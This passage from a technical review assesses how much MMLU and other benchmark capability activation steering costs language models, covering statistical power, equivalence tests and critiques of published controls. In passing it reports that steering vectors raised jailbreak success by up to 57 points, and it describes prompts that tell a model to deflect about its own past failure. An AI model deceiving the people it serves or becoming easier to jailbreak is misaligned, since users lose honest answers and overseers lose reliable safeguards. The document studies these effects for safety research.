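| 2,000 | over 99% | 77% | 33% |
| 14,079 | over 99% | over 99% | 94% |

With 100 questions, the control would miss a five-point loss more than half the time. With 500, it would miss a two-point loss about two-thirds of the time.

A drop of a given size is harder to detect when more answers flip, because gains and losses that cancel each other add noise. If the flip rate in the 500-question example were 28% instead of 14%, the power to detect a five-point drop would fall from 91% to 68%.

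Miller reaches a similar sample size from different assumptions. In his example, detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. He uses a two-sided test, which covers gains as well as losses and so requires somewhat more questions than a one-sided test.

When a model's answers involve some randomness, researchers can also reduce the noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. The benefit is limited because repetition doesn't reduce the noise that comes from which questions happen to be in the benchmark.

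Researchers can save computation by dropping questions that are very unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on a version of MMLU-Pro with written answers, adding some randomness each time. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. When they later altered the model, the other 6,428 questions accounted for 1,662 of the 1,864 flips.

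This shortcut is riskier when steering is strong, because a large disturbance might damage answers that are stable under slight randomness, and the shortened test omits those questions.

### Showing that any loss is small

Finding no significant loss on a control benchmark does not show that the model is unharmed. Suppose that, on 500 questions, a steered model gets 35 wrong that the baseline got right and 35 right that the baseline got wrong, so the two scores are identical. The flip rate is 14%, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.14/500), or 1.7 points. A 90% interval for the true change is therefore about ±2.8 points. The model could have lost two points of accuracy without the loss appearing in this sample of questions.

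Singh recommends an equivalence test to show that any change is small. Researchers first declare a margin, the largest change they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to see whether they can rule out a loss as large as the margin and a gain that large. Both tests pass exactly when the whole 90% interval lies within the margin. In the example above, the interval of ±2.8 points would be too wide for a two-point margin but would fit within a three-point one.

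Singh calculates the number of questions required as

n = f × ((1.645 + 0.842)/m)²

where f is the flip rate and m is the margin. The 0.842 comes from aiming for 80% power, and the formula assumes that the true change is zero. To find realistic flip rates, Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records, with models of 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The table shows the results for three benchmarks.

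| Benchmark | Median flip rate | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 8,656 | 2,164 | 962 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 2,993 | 749 | 333 |
| HellaSwag | 4.5% | 2,777 | 695 | 309 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many questions. A benchmark's difficulty is a poor predictor of how many are needed. GPQA is harder than MMLU but requires about a third as many questions because fewer of its answers flipped.

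These numbers give an 80% chance of passing each of the two one-sided tests, but only about a 60% chance of passing both, as the equivalence test requires. For an 80% chance of passing both with a two-point margin, researchers need about 3,000 MMLU questions or 960 HellaSwag questions.

Safety researchers usually need to rule out only a loss, as Raj does when choosing a steering strength. They then need only one of the two tests, and the numbers in the table do give 80% power. If the intervention does lower the score, many more questions are needed. When the true loss is one point, showing that it is smaller than two points takes about 8,700 MMLU questions instead of 2,164.

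These figures are only a starting point for steering, because the flip rates come from compressed models. The rates varied widely even among those models. For the middle half of Singh's MMLU comparisons, they ranged from 9.3% to 25.9%, which means about 1,400 to 4,000 questions for a two-point margin. Each comparison covered a single MMLU subject, so some of the spread comes from differences between subjects. The HellaSwag figures come from only 23 comparisons.

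Steered models may well flip more often, because strong steering can disturb a model much more than mild compression. In Kübler and colleagues' experiments, more drastic alterations produced more flips. The rate was about 4–9% for mild compression of Llama 3.1 8B, 13% for a much coarser version, and 21% for a related model with many of its weights removed. Researchers can measure their own steered model's flip rate on a small trial sample and put it into the formula.

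Singh gives no flip rate for CommonsenseQA. The benchmark has 1,221 questions, so researchers have 80% power to rule out a two-point loss only if the flip rate is below about 8%.

### What an unchanged score can hide

In Singh's collection, flips often cancel out. The median flip rate was 12%, more than five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these the two versions still differed on individual questions.

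The most extreme case was a set of 198 geography questions from MMLU. The compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others, so about a third of the results changed while the score stayed the same. Exact ties are more likely by chance on a small test, and the model came from an older, noisier group. The typical flip rate among the 145 comparisons was about 7%.

Most comparisons in the collection were inconclusive. In the older group, made up of community-made versions of models from 2023, 26.5% of comparisons showed a significant difference, 4.9% passed an equivalence test with a two-point margin, and about 69% did neither. In a newer group from a commercial developer, 78% did neither, although its models flipped only about a third as often.

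Singh also examined 16 published claims that compression had left a model's quality essentially unchanged. None of the sources had declared a numerical margin in advance, and none released the question-by-question results for the benchmarks behind its claim. Five gave too little information to assess. Of the other eleven, ten had used enough questions for a two-point margin, so sample size was a smaller problem than reporting. Singh proposes a standard with five requirements:

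1. Declare a margin before running the test.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the flip rate next to the change in accuracy.
4. State how many questions the test used and how many it needed.
5. Release the result for every question.

The last requirement is easy to meet, since the results for a few thousand questions fit in a file of a few megabytes. Without these results, outsiders cannot count the flips or repeat the test. The standard is not specific to compression, so safety researchers could adopt it unchanged.

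### How much small controls can detect

Many controls in steering research use far fewer questions than these calculations show are needed. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, used 570 MMLU questions. At a flip rate of 14%, a paired test with that many questions would detect a five-point drop 94% of the time but a two-point drop only 36% of the time. They found no significant effect, which is good evidence against a large loss but weak evidence against a small one.

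Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared four steering methods at many strengths in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*. As controls, they used the first five questions from each MMLU subject (285 in total) and the first ten from each MMLU-Pro category (140 in total). At a 14% flip rate, 285 questions give a 73% chance of detecting a five-point drop and a 23% chance for a two-point drop.

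Their samples were large enough to reveal a sharp fall in scores under strong steering. They also found that MMLU-Pro scores rose slightly under weak steering for three of the four methods. They suggested that the vectors might be acting as helpful noise, and that their own method might have shown no rise because it was more precisely targeted.

Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. With 140 questions, a single answer changes the score by 0.7 points, and at a 14% flip rate the 95% interval for one steering vector is about ±6 points. Soo and colleagues averaged the results of three vectors, which reduces the noise somewhat. But they tested all three vectors on the same 140 questions, so the average is less reliable than a test with three times as many questions would be.

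Noise is an even bigger problem for weak models. In *Deep Noir*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) steered models to recognise spam and checked for side effects with 200 questions from four MMLU subjects. The three models, each with about one billion parameters, started close to chance, at 22% to 29%. After steering, the score fell by 9.5 points for the Llama model, rose by 8.5 for the OLMo model and fell by 2.5 for the Gemma model.

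If a model guesses at random on four-option questions, two independent sets of guesses will have one right and one wrong answer on 37.5% of the questions. With 200 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is then 4.3 points, so changes of eight or nine points are only about two standard errors from zero. Bobe and colleagues described the changes as noisy. They also report a ten-point fall for Mistral 7B, a larger and more capable model. That fall is harder to attribute to chance, because the standard error would be below four points even if 30% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

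Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a more careful control in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*. They changed a few internal components in four Gemma 4 models to stop them from repeating themselves, then tested the models on 500 questions each from HellaSwag, WinoGrande (working out what an ambiguous word refers to) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text). None of the twelve comparisons showed a significant loss.

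The 95% intervals ranged from about ±3.5 to ±6.2 points. In the worst case, the smallest model's BoolQ score fell by 3.4 points, with an interval from a loss of 8.4 to a gain of 1.6. The researchers acknowledged the limited precision and reported no detectable regression instead of claiming the models were unharmed.

Lazaridis and colleagues could have obtained narrower intervals from the same answers. They calculated the intervals as if the two versions had answered separate sets of questions, which they noted was conservative. If the edited models' answers flipped as rarely on HellaSwag as those of Singh's compressed models did, a paired analysis of 500 questions would give an interval of about ±1.9 points, compared with the ±5 to ±6 they calculated.

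### Very small subsets

Some researchers have tried to make benchmarks much shorter by choosing informative questions. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested how well this works, using results from hundreds of models. They chose subsets of 10 to 1,000 questions and checked whether each subset ranked pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark. For each subset size, they found the smallest difference in accuracy at which the orders matched at least 80% of the time.

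With ten random MMLU questions, two models had to differ by 20 points for the difference to be detectable. One method of choosing the questions reduced this to 12.5 points, and the best method reduced it to about three. Once the subsets had about 250 questions, random selection did about as well as these methods, and differences of around two points were detectable.

This result is consistent with the power calculations, in which 500 questions were too few to detect a two-point drop, because putting models in the right order is much easier than finding a significant difference between them. At a flip rate of 14%, a model that has truly lost two points will score lower than the baseline on 250 questions about 80% of the time, but the difference will be significant only about 21% of the time. A model with no loss would also score lower about half the time, so a lower score alone is weak evidence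 of damage.

The chosen subsets may also be less suitable for testing steered models. The selection methods rely on patterns in how other models answer, such as which questions the same models tend to get right. An ordinary new model probably follows these patterns, but a steered model may fail in unusual ways. Random samples avoid this problem because they do not depend on how earlier models behaved. Yauney and colleagues did not test steered models.

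### Related questions and repeated tests

The calculations so far assume that each question provides separate evidence. This fails when questions come in related groups, or clusters. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands one passage may get all of its questions wrong. Miller corrects for this with the formula

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

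where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same cluster, s̄ is the average score, and the sum includes every such pair in both orders. If the scores within clusters are unrelated, the sum is close to zero. If they are identical, each cluster counts as a single question.

Miller found that correcting for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but increased it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading benchmark. To analyse a control, researchers would apply the same correction to the difference between the two versions' scores on each question.

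Of the three most common control benchmarks, CommonsenseQA has an obvious source of clusters, because its writers produced questions in groups of three about the same concept. Testing several steering vectors on the same questions, as Soo and colleagues did, also creates clusters. Treating 285 questions answered under three vectors as 855 independent results would make the test look more precise than it is.

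Adding questions does not remove the random variation that comes from creating the intervention. Singh compared two compression methods that both use a random sample of text, and repeated the comparison with five different samples. In five of eight cases, changing the sample changed which method scored higher. On MMLU, the variation between text samples was larger than the error from the choice of questions in every case.

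The example pairs used to compute a steering vector are also a sample, and a different set would give a slightly different vector, perhaps with different side effects. Researchers who want to make claims about a method, not just one vector, would need to compute several vectors from different examples and test each one.

Testing an intervention at many strengths makes a false positive more likely. If researchers test 20 harmless strengths at the 5% level, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant loss. In practice, neighbouring strengths give similar results on the same questions, so the chance is lower, but it is still above 5%.

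Holm's correction controls these false alarms with stricter p-value thresholds. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 5%/20, the next smallest below 5%/19, and so on until one misses its threshold. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that does this and stresses that the correction must include comparisons that researchers ran but did not report.

Chandrahas ranked nine well-known models by their MMLU scores. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons. These three gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points, on a test with about 14,000 questions. Pairing the models' results question by question might have made some of these gaps significant, but only overall scores were available.

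For safety controls, however, missing real damage is often a greater danger than a false alarm. A stricter threshold makes damage easier to miss, which favours the intervention. Researchers who want to show that steering is harmless have more reason to worry about selection. If they test many strengths and report the one with the best control score, that score is probably too high, because choosing the best score favours lucky results as well as good ones.

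Suppose an intervention lowers a model's accuracy by two points at each of ten strengths, and researchers test each strength on 500 questions with a 14% flip rate. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would on average be about 2.6 points too high, so the strength chosen for that score would appear to cause no loss. Errors that are similar across strengths would make this bias smaller.

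Lazaridis and colleagues give a real example of selection, although it concerns the intended effect of their intervention rather than its side effects. They searched for changes that would stop repetition in the smallest Gemma 4 model. One change to a single neuron eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 texts they had used for the search. On 96 new texts, it fixed five of the six loops but caused three new ones, leaving four. The improvement was not significant in a paired test.

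The remedy is to choose the intervention's strength using one set of questions and measure the loss on another. MMLU is large enough that researchers could use 4,000 of its test questions to compare strengths and still have about 10,000 left to test the one they chose.

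## How much capability does activation steering cost?

In published tests, adding a steering vector has lowered MMLU scores by almost nothing to nearly 50 percentage points. The drop was often three points or less at moderate strengths, but some methods caused much larger losses at their default or calibrated settings. Much of the difference comes from how strongly the vector disturbs the model. The drop also depends on how researchers derived the vector, where they added it, which model they steered and how they scored the answers.

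### The first results

Panickssery and colleagues ran one of the early capability controls for steering. They rewrote 570 MMLU questions as two-option questions and measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the correct option. Guessing would score 0.50, and the model scored 0.63 without steering. They then added or subtracted each of seven CAA vectors at layer 14.

| Vector | Added (strength 1) | Subtracted (strength −1) |
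|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Corrigibility | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Hallucination | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Myopic reward | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Survival instinct | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Sycophancy | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Refusal | 0.59 | 0.64 |

They reported no significant effect but gave no error bars, and several of the losses are probably real. If the probabilities in the table were ordinary accuracy scores with a flip rate of 14%, the 95% interval for each change would be about ±3 points, and average probabilities tend to be less noisy than right-or-wrong scores. Changes of one or two points could easily be chance, but falls of four to six points are harder to explain that way. The fall from 0.63 to 0.57 is more serious than it looks because it removes nearly half of the model's lead over guessing.

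Most of the losses occur in the directions that safety researchers would choose. Researchers would normally subtract the vectors for hallucination, sycophancy, myopic reward (taking a smaller reward sooner), survival instinct and coordination with other AIs, and add those for refusal and corrigibility (accepting correction from people). Six of these seven changes lowered the score by two to six points, while five of the seven opposite changes raised it slightly. The test covers only strengths of 1 and −1, although the dessert demonstration used 2 and −2.

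In October 2024, Anthropic published results for a wider range of steering strengths on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable topic or behaviour, such as Asian food or refusal. Feature steering strengthens or weakens chosen features while the model runs.

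The researchers tested 29 features at nine steering factors from −20 to 20. MMLU accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* reports a similar result for PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Most of the 29 features shared the same safe range.

These numbers do not apply to other models, because a factor of 5 may be a large disturbance in one model and a small one in another. The range is also approximate because, if the nine factors were evenly spaced, only −5, 0 and 5 fell inside it.

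A month later, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested refusal, a behaviour directly relevant to safety, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. When they strengthened refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, its scores for factual recall and reasoning fell. The steered model refused none of the benchmark questions, so extra refusals do not explain the lower scores.

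### How the loss grows with strength

Setting a steering vector's strength relative to typical activation length lets researchers compare models whose activations differ in length. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* to test vectors for moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. They measured the typical activation length at each layer on 10,000 web documents, then added or subtracted vectors up to 40% of that length. They tested eleven models on the same 2,000 MMLU questions at nine strengths, using letter scoring.

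The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three pairs of models. A base model has had only its initial training on text, and an instruct model has also been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Layer | Baseline | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 14 | 60.25% | −0.65 | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 14 | 62.90% | −2.85 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
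| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 18 | 68.90% | −5.20 | −2.15 | +0.05 | −1.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruct | 3 | 70.40% | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 31 | 56.40% | −4.65 | −1.85 | −2.25 | −4.35 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 11 | 57.65% | −0.90 | −0.15 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

None of the 11 models lost more than 2.25 points at relative strengths up to 0.2. At 0.4, two models lost about five points. With 2,000 questions and a flip rate of 14%, the 95% interval for a change is about ±1.6 points, so the five-point losses are clear, but most of the smaller changes could be chance.

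The sample is large enough to make some of the null results informative. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct lost at most 0.3 points at any strength, so a true loss of more than about two points is unlikely. But the Qwen3 30B Instruct result provides almost no evidence, because the model scored 26.45% before steering, barely above chance. Its base version scored about 76% in a related test, so the low score is probably due to a problem with letter scoring rather than a lack of knowledge.

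Yu and colleagues also used a gentler form of steering than CAA. They added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, so the model processed the earlier tokens normally and its later layers could still draw on them when choosing a letter. CAA adds the vector at every token after the prompt, and in a long answer each token generated under steering becomes part of the text that the model reads next. A relative strength of 0.2 could therefore reduce capability more in ordinary writing than it did in this test.

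Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, steered at every token instead. They studied how much the details of a moral dilemma affect a model's choice. For example, a model might be more willing to recommend smuggling illegal medicine for the user's child than for a stranger. They computed three vectors for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one each for an emphasis on consequences, emotional suffering and close relationships. Steering with a negative strength makes the model's choice depend less on that kind of detail.

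The tests covered eleven steering strengths from −5 to 5. MMLU accuracy was 68.8% without steering and stayed within 0.6 points of that at strengths between −1 and 2. At the extremes it fell by 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the vector and the direction of steering. HellaSwag scores declined similarly, although two of the vectors raised them by less than a point at some strengths.

MMLU accuracy peaked near zero steering strength and fell in both directions. Damage from steering would produce this pattern, whereas random variation would not tend to put the peak near the unsteered model. The losses may be modest partly because the researchers rescaled each activation to its original length after adding the vector, so steering could change only the activation's direction.

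These results also let us estimate how much MMLU accuracy falls when steering is strong enough to be useful. Without steering, an emphasis on consequences made the model about 8.9 points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action in the test dilemmas. Each unit of negative strength reduced this effect by about 2.2 points, so a strength of −4 would roughly cancel it. At that strength, MMLU accuracy was 0.7 points lower. Cancelling the effect of close relationships takes a strength between −3 and −4, which lowers accuracy by 1.5 to 2.2 points. The effect of emotional suffering was small even without steering, and a strength of −1 cancels it while lowering accuracy by half a point.

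Sauter and Schirmer summarise the trade-off as a loss of 1 to 3 points across the benchmarks, which understates the drops on ETHICS, a set of tests of moral judgment. With the consequences vector at −5, the average ETHICS score fell by four points. With the emotion vector at −5, accuracy on the commonsense-morality part fell by 12 points, from 70.8% to 58.6%.

Two of the five parts of ETHICS stayed at 49.7% and 50.1% at every strength, about what random guessing would score on yes-or-no questions. These two parts could not show any damage, and excluding them raises the average loss from four points to 6.6. ETHICS is also a poor capability control in this experiment because the vectors were meant to change the model's moral judgments.

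### Which layer the vector enters

Yu and colleagues observed that instruct models lost less accuracy than base models and suggested that instruction training makes a model's activations more robust. The choice of layer could also explain the difference. They steered each model at the layer where this changed its moral answers most effectively, and in the Qwen and Mistral pairs that layer was much later in the base model than in the instruct model.

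The two Llama 3.1 8B models were both steered at layer 14. At a relative strength of −0.4, the instruct model lost 2.85 points and the base model lost 0.65. One pair isn't enough to establish whether training affects the loss, but in the other pairs the effect of training can't be separated from the effect of the layer.

When a steering vector is added near the end of a model, few layers remain to correct the disturbance. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, and its base version received the vector at or next to the last one. A vector added that late acts almost directly on the probabilities of the answer letters and may push the model towards the same letter on every question. Counting how often the model chooses each letter with and without steering would be a simple check.

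Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so a relative strength of 0.2, unlike a fixed absolute strength, means a longer added vector in a late layer than in an early one. Researchers who want to know which layer can be steered with the least loss of capability should therefore compare layers at settings that change the target behaviour equally.

### Large losses at a default setting

The largest losses come from a test of Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour, and the tool generates examples with and without it, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish the two sets, and chooses new values for those features.

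Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer with 14 goals, such as being funny, concise or misleading. They used 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and asked two Llama models to reason in writing before answering. They compared steering, a simple instruction in the prompt, and the two combined. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each answer matched the goal and how coherent it was. The table gives both ratings out of five.

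| Model and method | Accuracy | Coherence | Match to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no intervention | 64.1% | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt | 66.2% | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 52.9% | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no intervention | 85.5% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt | 86.9% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Auto Steer | 73.4% | 3.9 | 3.6 |
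| Llama 3.3 70B, both | 79.0% | 4.4 | 3.3 |

The paper's summary compares Auto Steer with prompting and reports drops from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%. Compared with no intervention, Auto Steer lowers scores by 17.8 and 12.1 points. These losses are far too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

Part of the loss may come from the scoring method, which counted a reply as wrong if it didn't give its answer in a specified tag. Missing tags were strongly associated with incoherent text. The steered model may have been able to identify some of the correct answers it failed to tag, so letter scoring might have shown a smaller loss. Someone using the model would still not get a usable answer in those cases.

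This is one reason the results differ so much from those of Yu and colleagues. Their test had a model rank four letters after one pass through its layers, while this one had a model write an argument with steering active throughout, so errors could accumulate. Replies that the judge rated near 1 for coherence were correct 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for replies rated 5. The gap between the two kinds of scoring matters even more when steering is very strong, because the text can be reduced to repeated tokens.

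The researchers tested only the default strength, which most users of the tool would use. They acknowledge that a lower setting might have preserved more accuracy, and that the default may affect the two models to different degrees. Their experiment shows that the tool reduced accuracy at its default strength, but it can't show whether feature steering necessarily does so.

### Does the steered trait conflict with answering exam questions?

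Auto Steer reduced accuracy much more for some goals than for others. On the 8B model, accuracy was 61.4% when the goal was to be persuasive and 60.8% when it was to be concise or diplomatic, but 33.3% for emotional answers, 32.2% for humorous ones and 24.7% for educational ones. On the 70B model, steering toward motivational answers reduced accuracy to 36.3%, about 49 points below the model's overall score without steering.

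The small losses are uncertain because each goal has only 171 questions. Even at a flip rate of 14%, the 95% interval would be ±5.6 points, and strong steering probably produces more flips, which would widen the interval. The results for concise, diplomatic and persuasive answers are therefore compatible with no loss or with a loss of almost ten points. The losses of 30 or 40 points are too large to be explained by sampling error.

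A natural explanation is that some traits conflict with the task. Exam questions already call for concise or analytical answers, so steering towards these traits changes little. Jokes and emotion could interfere with the calculation the model needs to make. This fits the general pattern that traits rare in the model's ordinary answers were the most damaging.

But steering toward educational answers, which in this test meant accessible explanations, caused the largest loss on the 8B model, even though that goal hardly conflicts with answering exam questions. Prompting for the same 14 traits caused no loss on average. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the loss comes mainly from the way steering changes the activations, rather than from the traits themselves.

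Prompting also changed the model's behaviour less, which makes the comparison with it less decisive. The combined method is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. On the 8B model, it matched the requested traits more closely than Auto Steer alone, yet its accuracy was 6.6 points higher. If the traits themselves were causing the damage, a closer match should have lowered accuracy.

Another possibility is that an unusual trait requires a larger disturbance. Exam answers are already professional in tone, so Auto Steer may need to change the professionalism features only slightly. They contain almost no humour, so the tool may have to push the humour features far beyond their normal values for this kind of text. Researchers could test this by measuring the relative strength for each goal and comparing goals at equal strengths.

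### Comparing methods on the same model

CAA is one of several ways to derive a steering vector from the same examples. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared it with three others, including PCA, which uses the direction in which activations vary most, and ITI (inference-time intervention), an existing method for making models more truthful. For each method, they used separate calibration data to choose the steering strength that gave the most control over behaviour, without considering capability.

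They then ran four capability benchmarks: MMLU, RACE (reading comprehension), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and GLUE (a collection of language tasks). The table shows the results of steering Llama 2 7B Chat towards refusal. The first column gives the share of behavioural test questions on which the model chose the refusing answer.

| Method | Refusal | MMLU | RACE | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
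| No steering | 66% | 65% | 56% | 46% |
| CAA | 78% | 65% | 57% | 47% |
| ITI | 82% | 52% | 38% | 31% |
| PCA | 62% | 49% | 36% | 29% |

CAA increased refusal by 12 points without a visible loss of capability. ITI increased it by 16 points but lowered scores on the three benchmarks by 13 to 18 points. PCA lowered them just as much and slightly reduced refusal. The refusal scores are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 questions, so ITI's 4-point advantage over CAA may be only two answers.

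The same pattern held on average across the eight behaviours that Ding and colleagues tested on this model. PCA lowered scores by 14 points on MMLU and 20 on RACE, while CAA stayed within one point of the baseline on every benchmark. GLUE scores rose slightly under PCA, but they started at about 32%, roughly chance for a task with three options, so the rise is weak evidence that PCA preserved any ability.

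PCA may reduce general capability more than CAA because the direction in which activations vary most need not represent the target behaviour. It could also reflect a question's topic or the form of its answer, which the model needs for other tasks. CAA's subtraction cancels much of this unrelated variation.

For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Yu and colleagues built a second kind of vector by combining the ten sparse-autoencoder features closest to each moral concern. At a relative strength of 0.2, steering with this vector in either direction lowered MMLU scores by about 3.4 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for the ordinary vector. But the feature-based vectors also usually changed moral answers more, so a lower strength might have produced the same change in behaviour with a smaller drop in MMLU.

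Larger models often lose less capability, but size doesn't reliably predict the loss. In Ding and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 13B Chat lost four points on RACE and none on MMLU with PCA, far less than the 7B version lost. Yet Qwen 2.5 7B, which is close in size to the smaller Llama model, lost less than two points on average across MMLU, RACE and OpenBookQA. PCA also raised Qwen's refusals only from 74% to 76%. The vector may have disturbed that model only weakly, which would explain both results.

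Differences of one or two points between methods deserve little weight in this comparison. Without steering, the 13B Llama model scored about 59% on MMLU and the 7B model about 65%, though the larger model would be expected to score higher. A small sample or an unusual question format could explain this, and either would make such small differences hard to interpret.

These steering studies all used MMLU. Sauter and Schirmer also ran HellaSwag, but none of the studies with scores reported above used CommonsenseQA. OpenBookQA is the closest substitute because its questions combine simple scientific facts with everyday knowledge. Most of these tests could have missed a loss confined to everyday common sense.

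### A claim that performance was "virtually unchanged"

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports that CAA vectors can make a model much more or less vulnerable to attacks that try to extract harmful answers. To check whether general damage was the cause, the researchers ran MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge with free-form answers. They describe performance as "virtually unchanged" across all models and behaviours, with the largest changes typically below 5%.

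Their own results contradict this for two of the six models. The researchers steered each model with three vectors, for myopic reward, opposition to LGBTQ rights and self-awareness, at strengths of 1.5 and −1.5. The table gives each model's lowest and highest MMLU scores across these six settings.

| Model | No steering | Lowest steered score | Highest steered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 59.6% | 51.1% | 56.0% |
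| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 66.6% | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.1% | 42.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 78.2% | 75.0% | 78.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 82.7% | 81.1% | 81.4% |

Llama 2 7B Chat lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points of accuracy in each of the six tests. The largest loss removed about a quarter of its lead over random guessing. The researchers do not state how many questions they used, but a loss this large is unlikely to be due to chance unless the sample was very small. With 500 questions and a flip rate of 14%, 8.5 points would be about five standard errors.

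The largest change is a 12.3-point gain for Qwen 2.5 7B, which probably reflects a problem with the baseline. Yu and colleagues measured 70.4% for the same model without steering, 24 points higher than the 46.1% here. Letter scoring or answer extraction may have missed many of the model's correct answers, and some of the vectors may have made those answers easier to detect. If steering can raise the score by 12 points this way, the control could also hide a substantial loss of capability.

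Gemma 7B scored 22.0% in all seven conditions, three points below chance. The program would produce the same score if it recorded the same letter for every question. The model can do better, since *Look at the Text* measured 50.8% from its written answers. Gemma's unchanged score is therefore no evidence that steering preserved its capability.

The TriviaQA results raise a similar doubt. Each of the four Qwen models kept the same score, to one decimal place, under all six kinds of steering. Even rerunning a model without intervention can change a few answers, and three of these models' MMLU scores changed by more than a point. The vectors may have had no effect during the TriviaQA test. Comparing the answers question by question would show whether steering changed what the models wrote.

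The evidence for preserved capability is better for the other three Qwen models. The 3B model changed by at most half a point, and the 14B model lost at most 3.2 points. The 32B model scored about 1.5 points lower in all six tests. These losses are not independent, because a baseline score that was unusually high by chance would produce all of them, but they could also reflect a slight real loss.

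The paper's main conclusion does not depend on steering leaving capability unchanged. The researchers found that steering raised the success rate of attacks by up to 57 percentage points, and they counted only comprehensible harmful answers as successes. General damage to the model would normally make such answers harder to produce, so it is an unlikely cause of the increase. It is a more plausible cause of the decreases that some vectors produced. For Llama 2 7B Chat, a lower attack success rate under steering could be partly due to the loss of ability measured by MMLU.

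## Do other safety interventions cost less capability?

Some alternatives have reduced capability much less than adding a steering vector at every token, but several of them also changed the target behaviour less. Comparing methods therefore requires measuring both effects, ideally at settings where the methods change the behaviour equally.

### Steering only some tokens

Uniform steering alters the activation at every token, even where the model already behaves as intended. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that check each token first and leave many activations unchanged.

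Their main experiment concerns honesty. A system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) gives the model a role and describes a failure it committed earlier, such as missing a security hole in a code review. The affected user then asks about it. One version of the prompt ends by telling the model to report truthfully, and a malicious version tells it to deflect. The researchers collected answers to both versions of 50 scenarios and recorded the model's average activation at one layer for each answer.

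They then trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to separate the honest answers from the dishonest ones. The classifier provides a direction v̂, which is a vector of length one, and a threshold m. Each token's activation x has a position along this direction:

ρ = x · v̂

Both methods treat a token as dishonest if ρ is below m, and leave all other tokens unchanged. They differ in how far they move the dishonest ones. Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves each of them to the same target position s:

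x' = x + (s − ρ)v̂

The target lies α standard deviations beyond the average position of the honest answers. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) moves a token in proportion to its distance from the threshold:

x' = x + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

With α = 1, StMP moves a token as far above the threshold as it was below it. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the StTP target is 10. A token at −0.1 is barely on the dishonest side, but StTP moves it by 10.1. StMP moves it by only 0.8, even at α = 4, the strength the researchers chose for honesty.

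The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. A judge model assigned the behaviour scores, which measure how well steering counteracted a malicious prompt on a scale out of 100. In a second experiment, prompts told the model to be dismissive towards distressed users, and steering pushed it towards compassion.

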